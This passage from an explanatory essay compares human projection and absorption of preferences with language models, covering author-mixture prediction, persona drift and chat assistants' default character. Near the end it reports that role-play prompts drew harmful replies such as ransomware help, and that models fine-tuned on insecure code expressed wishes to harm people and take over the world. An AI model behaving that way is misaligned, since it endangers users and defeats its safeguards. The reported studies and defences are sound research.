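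In the first round, participants made 36 choices about splitting points with an anonymous partner. For example, they might choose between 5 points each and a split of 10 for themselves and 5 for the partner, or between 10 points each and that same split. Next they made 54 predictions about a second partner and learned after each one whether they were right. They then repeated the first 36 choices with a third partner who had no connection to the second, so they had no reason to copy the second partner to please or repay them.

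A program ensured that the second partner chose differently from the participant about half the time. Because each choice had two options, the participant's own preferences predicted the partner's choices no better than chance. Every participant therefore had something to learn about the partner, and projection could not improve anyone's overall accuracy.

Barnby and colleagues described each person's preferences with two numbers, α and β. An option is worth α times the person's own points, plus β times their lead over the partner if they are ahead. A positive β means the person enjoys being ahead. If α is 1, an equal split of 5 points each is worth 5, and taking 10 while the partner gets 5 is worth 10 + 5β, so the person chooses the equal split if β is below −1.

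They then fitted four models. In the first, people start by assuming that the partner's α and β are centred on their own, and later move their own toward what they have learned about the partner. The second model includes only the starting assumption, and the third includes only the later move. In the fourth, people start from a new guess about the partner and keep their own preferences unchanged. The table gives the main results, with the number of equal splits out of 12 choices of each kind.

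| | No diagnosis | Borderline personality disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting model | Both directions | Neither direction |
| Estimated share of the group it describes | 59% | 54% |
| Probability that it is the commonest model | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Correct predictions about the partner | 77.2% | 72.7% |
| Equal split chosen over more for oneself, first round | 2.87 | 5.22 |
| The same choice, last round | 2.03 | 3.78 |
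| Equal split chosen over less for the partner, first round | 9.67 | 9.60 |
| The same choice, last round | 9.15 | 9.38 |

In the group without a diagnosis, the model with both directions did best overall, although other models described about two fifths of the group better. This is good evidence that people can project onto someone and absorb from them within the same hour. The difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically reliable, so the patients seem to have done about as well using a different strategy.

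The patients still projected their self-interest onto the partner, but not their fairness. According to Barnby and colleagues, the patients' expectations about how much the partner cared about points closely followed their own preferences. The patients disliked being ahead about as much as the other group did (an average β of −6.6 against −7.5), but they began with almost no expectation about whether the partner would share this dislike (−0.5).

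The patients were also more certain of their own preferences. Under the formulas above, greater certainty should reduce absorption, and when the researchers fitted a model that allowed absorption to everyone's data, the patients' preferences did change less. This is surprising because clinicians associate the condition with an unstable sense of self.

### Doubts about the comparison

Both groups chose fewer equal splits in the last round than in the first. The partners were, on average, much less concerned with equality than the participants, so if people simply become less generous as a session wears on, they will on average have moved toward their partners. Barnby and colleagues had no group that made both rounds of choices without learning about a partner, so they could not subtract such a drift. Nor do the counts themselves show that the patients changed less. Their equal splits fell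 by 1.44 out of 12 when the alternative was more for themselves, compared with 0.84 in the other group. (Averages can hide people who moved in opposite directions, which is one reason to fit a model to each person.)

The journal eLife published its reviewers' comments on the first version of *Self-other generalisation*. Two of the three reviewers described the work as exploratory, although the final paper opens with hypotheses that its results support. One reviewer objected that the researchers had compared estimates from different models, because a different model fit each group best. The researchers then fitted all four models to every participant, and most of the differences remained. With models that include projection, however, the patients revised their beliefs about the partner's concern for equality more than the other group did, whereas in the original analysis they had revised them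 less.

The same reviewer suggested a better approach, fitting everyone with a single model that estimates how far each person's first guess about the partner lies from their own preference. The published models treat projection as all or nothing, so they don't describe a person who gives her own preference half the weight well. The opera example, with its adjustable weight w, shows that such a person would be ordinary.

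Another reviewer pointed out that therapy for borderline personality disorder often aims to stabilise the sense of self and separate self from other. The researchers had recruited most of the patients through services that treat the condition, so greater certainty and less absorption might result from treatment. The study cannot rule this out, because it compared people who already differed in many ways. The researchers softened their claims about causes, including a statement that childhood adversity disrupts the process. In the final version, people who reported more childhood trauma changed their self-interest slightly less (a correlation of −0.25), which is compatible with several explanations.

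The reviewers also raised a conflict with earlier research. In *A computational signature of self-other mergence in Borderline Personality Disorder*, Story and colleagues (2024) had 38 people with the disorder and 74 without it track a slowly changing quantity while predicting what another person believed about it. Doing this well requires not attributing one's own new information to the other person. The patients did this less well (an effect size of 0.64) and tended to predict that the other person shared their beliefs. Ereira and colleagues (2020) had studied the same skill in tasks where two people sometimes see different information. They found that training could change how sharply people separated self from other, which suggests that this separation is partly learned.

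So people with the same diagnosis projected more than others in one task and less in the other. This may be because the belief task gives participants new information of their own about the matter they are judging for someone else, which they must hold back, whereas nothing in the points task draws their attention to their own preference while they predict. The patients did project their self-interest in the points task, and projected less than others only when predicting how the partner felt about being ahead of someone else. A tendency to confuse self and other may therefore be too broad a description of any group, with or without a diagnosis.

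### Learning a role one is about to take on

Garcia-Arch, Sabio-Albert and colleagues (2025), in *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, studied how people learn about a kind of person they expect to become. First-year psychology students in Barcelona rated themselves from 1 to 100 on a trait such as "sociable", guessed how sociable a well-adapted psychology student is, and then saw the average answer of older psychology students. They did this for 50 traits. Other first-years, none of whom planned to become police officers, did the same for a well-adapted police officer. In a second experiment, women pregnant with their first child learned about either mothers or police officers.

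In the best of five models, a participant's guess is

γS + (1 − γ)L,

where S is her self-rating and L is what the feedback so far suggests, including feedback on related traits. This has the same form as the opera formula, and γ measures how far she leans on herself.

| | Own upcoming role | Police officer |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Pregnant women | 0.43 | 0.33 |

If a student rates herself 40 for being organised and the feedback points to 80, she would guess 67 for a good psychology student and 71 for a good police officer. In both experiments, participants gave their self-ratings more weight than was best for predicting the feedback, and the excess was larger for their own upcoming role.

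Garcia-Arch and colleagues conclude that people use their self-concept to limit what they learn about a new role, because a large gap between themselves and the role would be uncomfortable. A disorganised student, for example, would decide that good students are not very organised. But if people were protecting themselves this way, they should learn less from feedback that widened the gap than from feedback that narrowed it, and models with separate learning rates for the two kinds of feedback did not fit better. The steady pull toward a self-rating the student gave seconds earlier could also be ordinary anchoring, made stronger by feeling more similar to psychology students than to police officers.

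Absorption could also produce part of the result, as in the studies of in-groups. Participants rated themselves on each trait only once, but they had already seen a lot of feedback by the time they reached the later traits. A student who has learned that good psychology students are sociable may then rate herself as friendlier. Because the order of the traits was random, Garcia-Arch and colleagues could check this in their existing data by comparing the "friendly" self-ratings of students who had already seen the feedback on "sociable" with those of students who had not.

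## Language models trained to predict many authors

A first-year student guessing how organised a good psychology student is can start from how organised she is herself. A language model predicting what such a student will write has no obvious equivalent of her self-rating, and whether something else plays that role depends on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text. A chat assistant is a base model trained further to answer as one consistent character, so it much more plausibly has a self. Much of the evidence comes from chat assistants, even where researchers explain their results by how base models learn.

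### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in existing text. The usual penalty for each of these tokens is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and 1.61 for a probability of 0.2.

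Nobody tells the model who wrote a passage, but the writer affects what comes next. A product review that opens with a complaint about the zip will probably end negatively too, so a model that picks up the reviewer's attitude from the first sentence will predict the rest more accurately. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The activity of a single unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews were favourable. The researchers could control whether the network wrote praise or complaints by fixing that unit at a high or low value.

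Andreas also built a much simpler case, an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. The first type believes one set of statements, the second another, and the third both, including the contradictions. Each article lists statements its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles with no author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% could only have come from the third. A linear formula applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author 98% of the time.

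That may be as good as anyone could do. Suppose each token is one statement, and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. Then in one article out of 16, an author of the third type will draw his first five statements from a single set and look just like one of the other authors. Since his type writes a third of the articles, even a perfect reader would misidentify the author in one article out of 48, or about 2%.

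### A weighted average over types of author

The ideal prediction averages what each type of author would write, weighted by how probable each type is given the text so far:

P(word | text so far) = Σ P(word | type) × P(type | text so far).

For example, suppose 70% of the people who post on a forum are students and 30% are lawyers. A student uses the phrase "with respect" in a given post with probability 0.1, and a lawyer does so with probability 0.4. Someone writes a post containing the phrase, and another user then asks whether the writer enjoys karaoke.

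| | Student | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the phrase | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability of using the phrase | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Probability after the phrase | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Probability of answering "yes" | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The fourth row shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.19. The predicted probability of "yes" is 0.8 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.42, down from 0.62 before the phrase.

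The types can be much finer than occupations. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) averages over speakers' emotions, beliefs and goals, so the same person in two moods counts as two cases. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) gives the formula for any family of sources whose individual settings the predictor doesn't know. The formula's weights depend on the whole sequence so far, so what a source did in one context also changes the predictions for it in others.

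Training rewards this average, but a trained network may not compute it. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) tested this on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. In one case, each training sequence came from a yes-or-no source with its own hidden rate of yeses. The trained network's predictions implied beliefs about this rate that closely matched the exact answers, both before and after it had processed any data.

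Nobody can calculate the exact answers for internet text, so it is unknown how closely large models approach the ideal. They do sometimes miss it, by writing sentences that no plausible type of author would write together. Andreas quotes a passage by an early GPT-3 model in which the narrator says she had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls that her mother always made it for her.

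### What projection and absorption would require

The yes-or-no sources pose the same problem as Dawes's urn, except that a network predicting yeses and noes has only the answers in the text. People estimating how many others would wear a sandwich board also have their own answer, which the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) counts among the n and which they project onto others.

Projection therefore requires a self whose answers are the starting point. In the opera formula, wS + (1 − w)G, the term S represents those answers. The author-mixture formula has no such term, because every probability in it belongs to some type of author.

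Absorption requires a self that changes and stays changed. While a base model processes a document, its parameters normally stay fixed, and only the probabilities it assigns to different types of author change. If the first ten pages of a document are by a white supremacist, the model will predict more of the same on the eleventh, which may look like what Laurent looked for in his participants. But the model starts the next document with its original probabilities.

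Each training passage changes the model's parameters to make what its author wrote more likely. This could be called absorption from millions of people, though it makes the model better at predicting each of them without making its output as a whole resemble any one of them. Andreas argues that a model trained on authors who contradict each other should not, as a whole, hold any belief about what they dispute, and that only the authors it imitates have beliefs.

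A base model could also reproduce projection and absorption because people show them. Suppose a researcher gives it a transcript in which a man rates his own boldness 2 and a colleague's 6, and is about to rate himself again. If people in that position tend to answer 3, an accurate model will give 3 a high probability. This prediction is about the man, so it is not evidence about whether the model has a self that changed.

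This picture dates from September 2022, when a pseudonymous essay for AI safety researchers compared a language model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that obey them. The same laws govern people and rocks without resembling either. The essay called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. Andreas's paper followed in December.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) adds a comparison with the game of twenty questions. An honest player thinks of an object and answers questions about it, whereas a language model playing the same role never settles on an object and only has to keep its answers consistent with at least one. Each answer rules out some objects, just as each sentence of a dialogue rules out some characters. On the simulator view, a base model has no self to return to after playing a character, unlike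 the person in Gordon's account, who can go back to being herself after transforming herself into Mr Tees.

### Authors who have written little

Predictions about an author who has written only a few sentences have to rely mostly on what similar authors write. Suppose lawyers' average liking for opera is μ, and one lawyer's n remarks about opera suggest an average liking of x. The best estimate of his real liking is

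μ + (x − μ) × n / (n + c),

where c is the variance of remarks by the same author divided by the variance between lawyers. Let μ be 3, x be 6 and c be 4. After one remark the estimate is 3.6, after four it is 4.5, and after 36 it is 5.7.

The first estimate is close to a stereotype. If the text does not even reveal that the author is a lawyer, the estimate falls back on the average over everyone, which is close to Karniol's prototype of people in general. (Ames's regression could not measure how much a base model projects unless someone first decided which answers were the model's own.)

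*Universal priors* (2026) compared a trained transformer with the exact estimator for problems of this kind, in cases simple enough to calculate. The gap between the two was small relative to the exact estimator's own excess error. The pull toward the average reduces error overall but increases it for unusual people, as projection did for Krueger and Clement's least typical students. For example, a model needs a lot of text from a lawyer who adores opera before it can predict him accurately.

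### What could stand in for a self

A group that dominates the training data could bias a model's predictions much as a person's own views bias her predictions about others. Kang and colleagues note that base models reflect the demographics and habits of people who write on the web. Suppose students wrote 90% of the forum's training posts but make up only 70% of its current users. After the phrase "with respect", the model then gives "yes" to karaoke a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.42. It errs in the same direction as a student who projects her love of karaoke onto a lawyer.

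Evidence should correct this kind of error quickly. If the writer uses the phrase in three separate posts, the two predictions become 0.27 and 0.22, which closes three-quarters of the gap. By contrast, in Krueger and Clement's study, twenty imagined strangers narrowed the gap between students by only a quarter. In simple cases, researchers can calculate how fast a distorted starting assumption fades. A pull in one direction that lasted much longer would look more like projection.

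Shared parameters are a more likely source of a lasting pull, because a model uses the same parameters to predict a chemist and a ten-year-old. According to Kang and colleagues, both base models and chat assistants struggle to "unknow" things when they imitate people with less education. This difficulty resembles the failure to set aside one's own information that Story and colleagues measured in people. Base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them.

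Kang and colleagues give no measurements for this, and the training data could explain it even if the model's own knowledge doesn't affect its predictions. Children rarely write about chemistry, so most text on the subject comes from adults who know the answers. A fair test would train two models on the same writing by novices and give one a large amount of expert text as well. Both would then get long passages by someone who is clearly a novice. If the model with more expert text still predicted fewer of the novice's mistakes, its knowledge would be affecting its predictions about someone who lacks that knowledge.

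Even then, the resemblance to a self would be limited. Knowing chemistry is not a character trait, and a model whose knowledge leaked into every prediction might still have no preference of its own about opera or karaoke.

### Groups that outsiders describe

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) had 3,200 people answer open questions about matters such as immigration and what it is like to be a woman in America. Some wrote as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers also told 2023 versions of four models, Llama-2-Chat, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of the same 16 groups.

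Wang and colleagues compared four models' answers with people's answers on six measures of similarity, giving 24 comparisons for each group on questions about what its members' lives are like. When the models answered as a white person, their answers were reliably closer to outsiders' imitations than to white people's own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The same pattern appeared in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On questions about politics, it mostly disappeared for white people (15 of 48 comparisons) but persisted for the other two groups (27 and 32 of 48). On tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, the identity in the prompt made little difference.

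When GPT-4 answered the question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it dwelt on being unable to see the crowds at the border. A sighted person asked to imagine being blind might well focus on the same thing. Wang and colleagues point out that online text seldom records who wrote it, and that a phrase such as "a blind person" is at least as likely to come from someone outside the group as from a member. If the model learned its answer from outsiders, it is reproducing their stereotypes, and perhaps their projections too.

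In the author-mixture formula, a label such as "Black man" or "Black woman" is evidence of a text's topic more than of its author. A name is better evidence of the author, because names often appear beside what their owners wrote. When the researchers replaced these labels with names such as Darnell Pierre, the answers often moved closer to those of Black participants, though not in every model.

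The models also gave less varied answers than people did, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. When the researchers sorted each set of 100 answers into five categories, answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

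Wang and colleagues blame the training penalty, which they think rewards the likeliest answer at the expense of the rest. This is doubtful because, on average, the penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. In the forum example, an ideal model gives "yes" a probability of 0.42, so a program that draws 100 answers at random from that prediction will get about 42 "yes" answers. The answers are all the same only if the program always picks the likelier one.

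None of the four models was a base model. The researchers included Wizard Vicuna to represent models without alignment training, but its developers had tuned it on chatbot-style responses. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions or to reason. Each model continued conversations from five collections, eight times per conversation. The larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 against human replies from Reddit and two collections of chats with AI, on a scale where 1 means two sets of texts are statistically indistinguishable. The instruction-tuned versions scored substantially lower.

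Flattening therefore seems to come mainly from the later training. That training may not explain the caricatures, because base models learn from the same outsiders' descriptions. Kang and colleagues did not compare identity groups, and a model could match Reddit as a whole while misrepresenting its blind users.

### Predicting one person's choices

A model that infers the author from the text should predict a person better as it sees more of what that person has done. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tuned the base model Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. They set aside a tenth of the participants and tested how well the tuned model, also called Centaur, predicted those participants' choices.

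| Model | Average penalty per choice | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models for each experiment | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without tuning | 0.58 | 56% |

Each transcript included the participant's earlier choices, so Centaur could adjust to the individual. The psychologists' models each used one set of parameters for all participants, which limited how far they could adjust. Part of Centaur's advantage may therefore come from adapting to the person, as one would expect from the author-mixture formula, rather than from a better account of people in general.

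Centaur also reproduced differences between people. In one two-stage game, some players repeat whatever choice was just rewarded, others plan ahead, and many do a bit of both. When Centaur played, its games covered the same range of strategies and did not cluster around an average player.

In another test, Centaur took the place of participants who had to predict other players' moves in economic games. It was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% of the time about artificial ones, and the original participants had shown the same pattern. People would show this pattern if they predicted others by consulting themselves, but a model can learn it from people's choices without having a self to consult. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a related objection to taking Centaur's success in predicting people as a sign that it works as human minds do.

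Descriptions of the participants barely changed language models' predictions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled a larger collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. They added interview-style answers about each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations in both base and instruction-tuned models. It was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

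This could mean that the models use such facts poorly. But each transcript also contained the participant's earlier choices, and after fifty choices in a gambling task, a person's age may add little information. Looking only at the first few choices in each session would separate the two explanations. If age made no difference even in these early choices, in tasks where children and adults behave differently, that would be evidence against the idea that base models weigh types of author as the formula requires.

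*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) seems to point toward stereotyping. Its "digital twins" are language models, presumably chat assistants, prompted with extensive information about a real person. The twins' answers were closer to those of twins given only the person's demographic details than to the person's own. They were also further from the answers of a model with no persona, which would be unexpected if the model mainly projected a default character.

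A twin can be closer to the demographic prediction than to the real person without stereotyping too much. Suppose people's answers within a demographic group have variance 1, and the extra information explains a share r² of it. An ideal twin's average squared distance is then r² from the demographic prediction and 1 − r² from the real person, so even an ideal twin is closer to the stereotype when the information explains less than half of the variance. To show that the twins stereotype too much, researchers would have to estimate r² and compare the twins with that ideal.

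### Base models and their tuned versions

If base models fit many authors because they have no single character, further training toward one character should make them worse at predicting people. Binz and colleagues (2026) found that instruction-tuned models fitted human choices worse than their base versions did, by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and that models trained to reason did worse by 0.14. Over successive generations of Qwen models, the base models kept improving, but the gap between them and their instruction-tuned versions grew from 0.02 to 0.16.

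Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, tested one part of this training, in which models learn to give the answers people prefer. This part made human-written answers less probable, even when both the answers and the preferences came from people. The drop was larger when the training was stronger, and it appeared whether the training followed people's preferences or went against them. People evidently don't always want an AI to give the answers they would give themselves.

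Tuned models predict people worse than base models in some settings but not in others. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with tuned versions from the same developers on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. They excluded pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the valid answers, and pairs in which both models predicted poorly. The base model came closer to the human decisions in 213 of the remaining comparisons and the tuned model in 22. The result was different in the first round and in one-off decisions.

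| Decisions | Base model closer | Tuned model closer |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Price negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Price negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to tuned models predicting what people approve of. People often behave much as textbooks recommend in a single round, but over several rounds they bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. Base models have learned from text written by people who do the same.

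The author-mixture formula suggests another explanation. A model has no evidence about the player in the first round, but by the fifth it has seen four of his decisions. Base models may make better use of this evidence. Researchers could test this by showing both kinds of model a player's decisions from one game before the first round of another. If base models then predicted the first round better too, their advantage would come partly from working out who was playing.

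## Chat assistants: projection from a default character, and training that changes it

A chat assistant can supply the self-rating that a base model lacks, because its developers train it to answer as a single character. In this later stage, called post-training, they use conversations between a user and an assistant to adjust the model's parameters so that the assistant's replies become more helpful, accurate and harmless. The model's default character is the set of traits and opinions it shows when nobody asks it to speak as someone else. Projection would mean that the model attributes those traits to other people, and absorption would mean that its own traits shift lastingly toward those of someone it has imitated or read about.

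In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open models. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, while answering 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over its answers into one long list of numbers, and they did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The lists differed most along a scale from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant lay only 3% of the way in from the consultants' end, but much nearer the middle on the next nine scales.

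Lu and colleagues subtracted the network's average activity across roles from its activity as the default assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and they could push a model along it while it answered. When they told the Qwen model that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed it away from the assistant end of the axis, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo.

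The direction also affects base models. Pushing two of them toward the assistant's end made them complete "My job is to" more often with supportive professions such as therapy, and less often with religious callings. Lu and colleagues infer that the default character comes mainly from helpful human types already represented in the network, and that being an AI was added later.

### Testing an assistant for projection

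Krueger and Clement's test for overprojection needs only small changes. Researchers would have an assistant answer many questions for itself and guess how particular people had answered them, then fit

guess = a + b × person's answer + c × group average + w × assistant's answer.

The terms with b and c account for what the assistant gets right about the person and the group. A positive w means its errors lean toward its own answers. Suppose an assistant rates opera 6 and guesses 4 for a lawyer who rates it 2 and whose colleagues average 3. One such error could be chance, but a pattern of them would make w positive. Each experiment below lacks part of this design.

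Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave the four stories from the 1977 false consensus study to four models. Each model played 40 undergraduates who differed in name, gender and nationality. When the models chose freely, their answers were too uniform to form two camps (all 40 of GPT-4's students wanted to write their term papers alone), so the researchers told each student which option he or she had picked and asked what percentage of people would agree. The table gives the gap between the two camps' estimates for the same option, in percentage points.

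| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Students in 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Vote on space research | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | about 9 |

(Choi and colleagues print 17.2 for the students in the last row, but that seems to be the average gap across all four original stories. The other three gaps then imply about 9.)

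The researchers supplied the choices, so these gaps cannot come from the models' own preferences. A model that has learned from text how students generalise from themselves would produce a gap for any student it played. Some of the estimates also look like stock answers. On the space vote, the students GPT-4 played estimated agreement with their own choice at 60% on average, whichever way they had supposedly voted.

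In a second study, Choi and colleagues added reasons for or against the assigned choice. If the choice adds c to the gap and the reasons add or subtract r, supportive reasons give a gap of c + r and opposing reasons give c − r, so the two gaps average to c. On the supermarket story, Claude's gaps were 29.0 and −29.5, so c was −0.25. For GPT-4, c was 5.25. The reasons in the prompt accounted for most of the gap, and Claude's estimates hardly depended on what its students had supposedly chosen. With no reasons supplied, Claude's gap was 25.5, perhaps because a stated choice suggests reasons for making it.

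The models' uniformity would not have mattered for Krueger and Clement's method, which compares one respondent's answers across many questions. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) comes closer to providing such data. It asked 35 models whether they agreed with a large set of statements and whether most people would agree. The two answers matched about 90% of the time. This need not involve projection, because a model that shared the majority's view on every statement and judged that view perfectly would give matching answers every time. The informative statements are those on which a model disagrees with the majority. The study also had people's own ratings, so it could check whether models wrongly predict that most people agree with them on these statements.

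### Rational gamblers and polite customers

An older result looks more like projection. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had models predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. Here, a perfectly rational player always picks the gamble with the higher expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. People's real choices correlated with this rule at 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions of those choices, made after reasoning step by step, correlated with it at 0.94, and its answers when asked what "you" would choose correlated with it at 0.90.

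GPT-4o chose gambles largely by expected value and predicted that people would do the same. But even if expected value were the only link between its predictions and its own choices, the two would correlate at 0.94 × 0.90, or about 0.85. A test for projection would need to check whether, on gambles where its own choice departed from expected value, its predictions departed in the same direction.

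Liu and colleagues also report two results that are evidence against projection. GPT-4-Turbo's predictions correlated with the rule at 0.93 when it wrote out its reasoning but at only 0.41 when it did not, so working through the sums probably produced much of the rationality. And when GPT-4o predicted the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen, so it could evidently set the rule aside for a different target. People also overestimate how rationally others behave, and a model could have learned this expectation from what people write.

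Newer models may not show the same pattern. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger or more advanced models give more human-like answers of their own on tasks about preferences, though the advanced models often answer rationally on tasks about beliefs. An assistant with human-like tastes would make smaller errors by projecting them, so a test would need more questions to detect the projection.

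More recent evidence comes from simulated customers, since researchers often test an assistant by having a second model play the customer. According to a review in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), simulated customers write long, polite, explanatory messages and cooperate more than real ones, so the assistants being tested look better than they are. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) describes something similar in opinions about designs. Real people mentioned feelings and specific details, while models playing people often relied on general ideas such as clarity. The models also tended to leave out behaviour that conflicts with being helpful, harmless and honest.

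*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models trained specifically to write the customer's side of a conversation did so better than GPT-4o, while larger assistants were not necessarily better at playing customers. This would be expected if an assistant's default character interferes with playing the customer.

But a model that writes politely while playing a rude customer may judge the customer correctly and still be unable to imitate them. Asking the model to rate how curt, patient or long-winded real customers are would help test this. If its ratings were accurate and only its performances were too polite, the default character would be limiting what it can act out, and w in the formula could still be zero.

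When models rate people, they make errors that several theories could explain. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model inferred people's scores on five personality traits from their stated preferences. It identified every high score but only 0 to 40% of the low ones. *PACIFIC* suggests that post-training taught the model to treat low scores, such as a preference for routine over new experience, as bad things it shouldn't attribute to a user. An assistant that sees itself as open-minded and projects this onto users would miss the same low scores. Neither explanation easily accounts for the model finding every high score on neuroticism, where high scores are the undesirable ones. The model may just be inclined to answer "high".

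Even a clearly positive w would leave some doubt about projection, because the same training text could shape both an assistant's opinions and its picture of people. Researchers could address this by changing the default character. They might train one copy of an assistant to rate opera 6 and another to rate it 2, then ask both to guess how lawyers would rate it. If the copies guessed 3.8 and 3.0, a fifth of the difference in their own ratings would have carried over to their guesses. A third copy, trained on the same amount of text about a named stranger who loves opera, would show how much of this effect came from just reading about opera lovers.

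### Role-play within a conversation

Like a base model partway through a document, an assistant keeps what it picks up in a conversation only while the text remains in its context window. During that time, playing a role affects its later answers. Lu and colleagues had models answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then asked a question that could draw a harmful reply, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first answer lay from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The role itself also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both lay about equally far from the assistant.

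This is weak evidence of absorption, because nobody had told the models that the role was over. They may still have been in character, just as the students who imagined being cheerleaders may still have been in character when they answered the questionnaire.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues tested assistants that had not been assigned a role. Other models played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, lasting up to 15 turns. The assistants stayed near their usual place on the axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about the nature of AI. The content of a user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that an assistant's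 position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

That differs from a changed self-concept, which a person carries into the next conversation. Researchers could easily test this by having a user ask for help with a spreadsheet after fourteen messages about grief, then checking whether the reply falls where replies about spreadsheets usually do.

Lu and colleagues also prevented the drift directly. Let h be the network's activity at some layer, v the axis as a vector of length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ the distance that h extends along it. They chose a minimum distance τ and replaced h with

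h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

If τ is 5, the rule adds 2 along the axis when h extends to 3 and changes nothing when h extends to 7. When prompts used role-play to elicit harmful replies, applying the rule at several layers cut those replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The position on the axis therefore has a causal effect on behaviour.

Assistants' choices can also move toward other people's. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models learned that people had chosen, for example, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. People may have chosen this only because 28 is more than 26, but ChatGPT-4o always interpreted it as a liking for Tenits. The models' own choices then leaned toward the currency that people had picked (an effect size of 0.72), though less so when this meant giving up more. The shift resembles the one in the patience experiments, where participants moved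 toward a partner's discount rate. But the models may simply have drawn the wrong conclusion about what Tenits are worth, in which case the assistant's character has not changed.

A general tendency to agree could also produce such shifts. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) takes people's beliefs before and after they saw what others believed, and compares them with the answers of models simulating those people. The simulated people changed their beliefs more than the real people did, and moved more consistently toward the beliefs of those around them. So an assistant that shifts toward a character it has just played might also shift after only seeing that character's opinions.

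Researchers can separate these possibilities more easily with an assistant than Meyer and colleagues could with people, because they can rerun a conversation many times from the same point. In some runs the assistant would imagine being a bold colleague, and in others it would only read a description of him. At the end of every run, researchers would tell the assistant to speak as itself again and ask it to rate its own boldness. The baseline self-rating could come from separate runs, so that the assistant would have no earlier answer to copy.

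### Training on a character's behaviour

Unlike a conversation, further training changes a model's parameters, so the change remains in every later conversation. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

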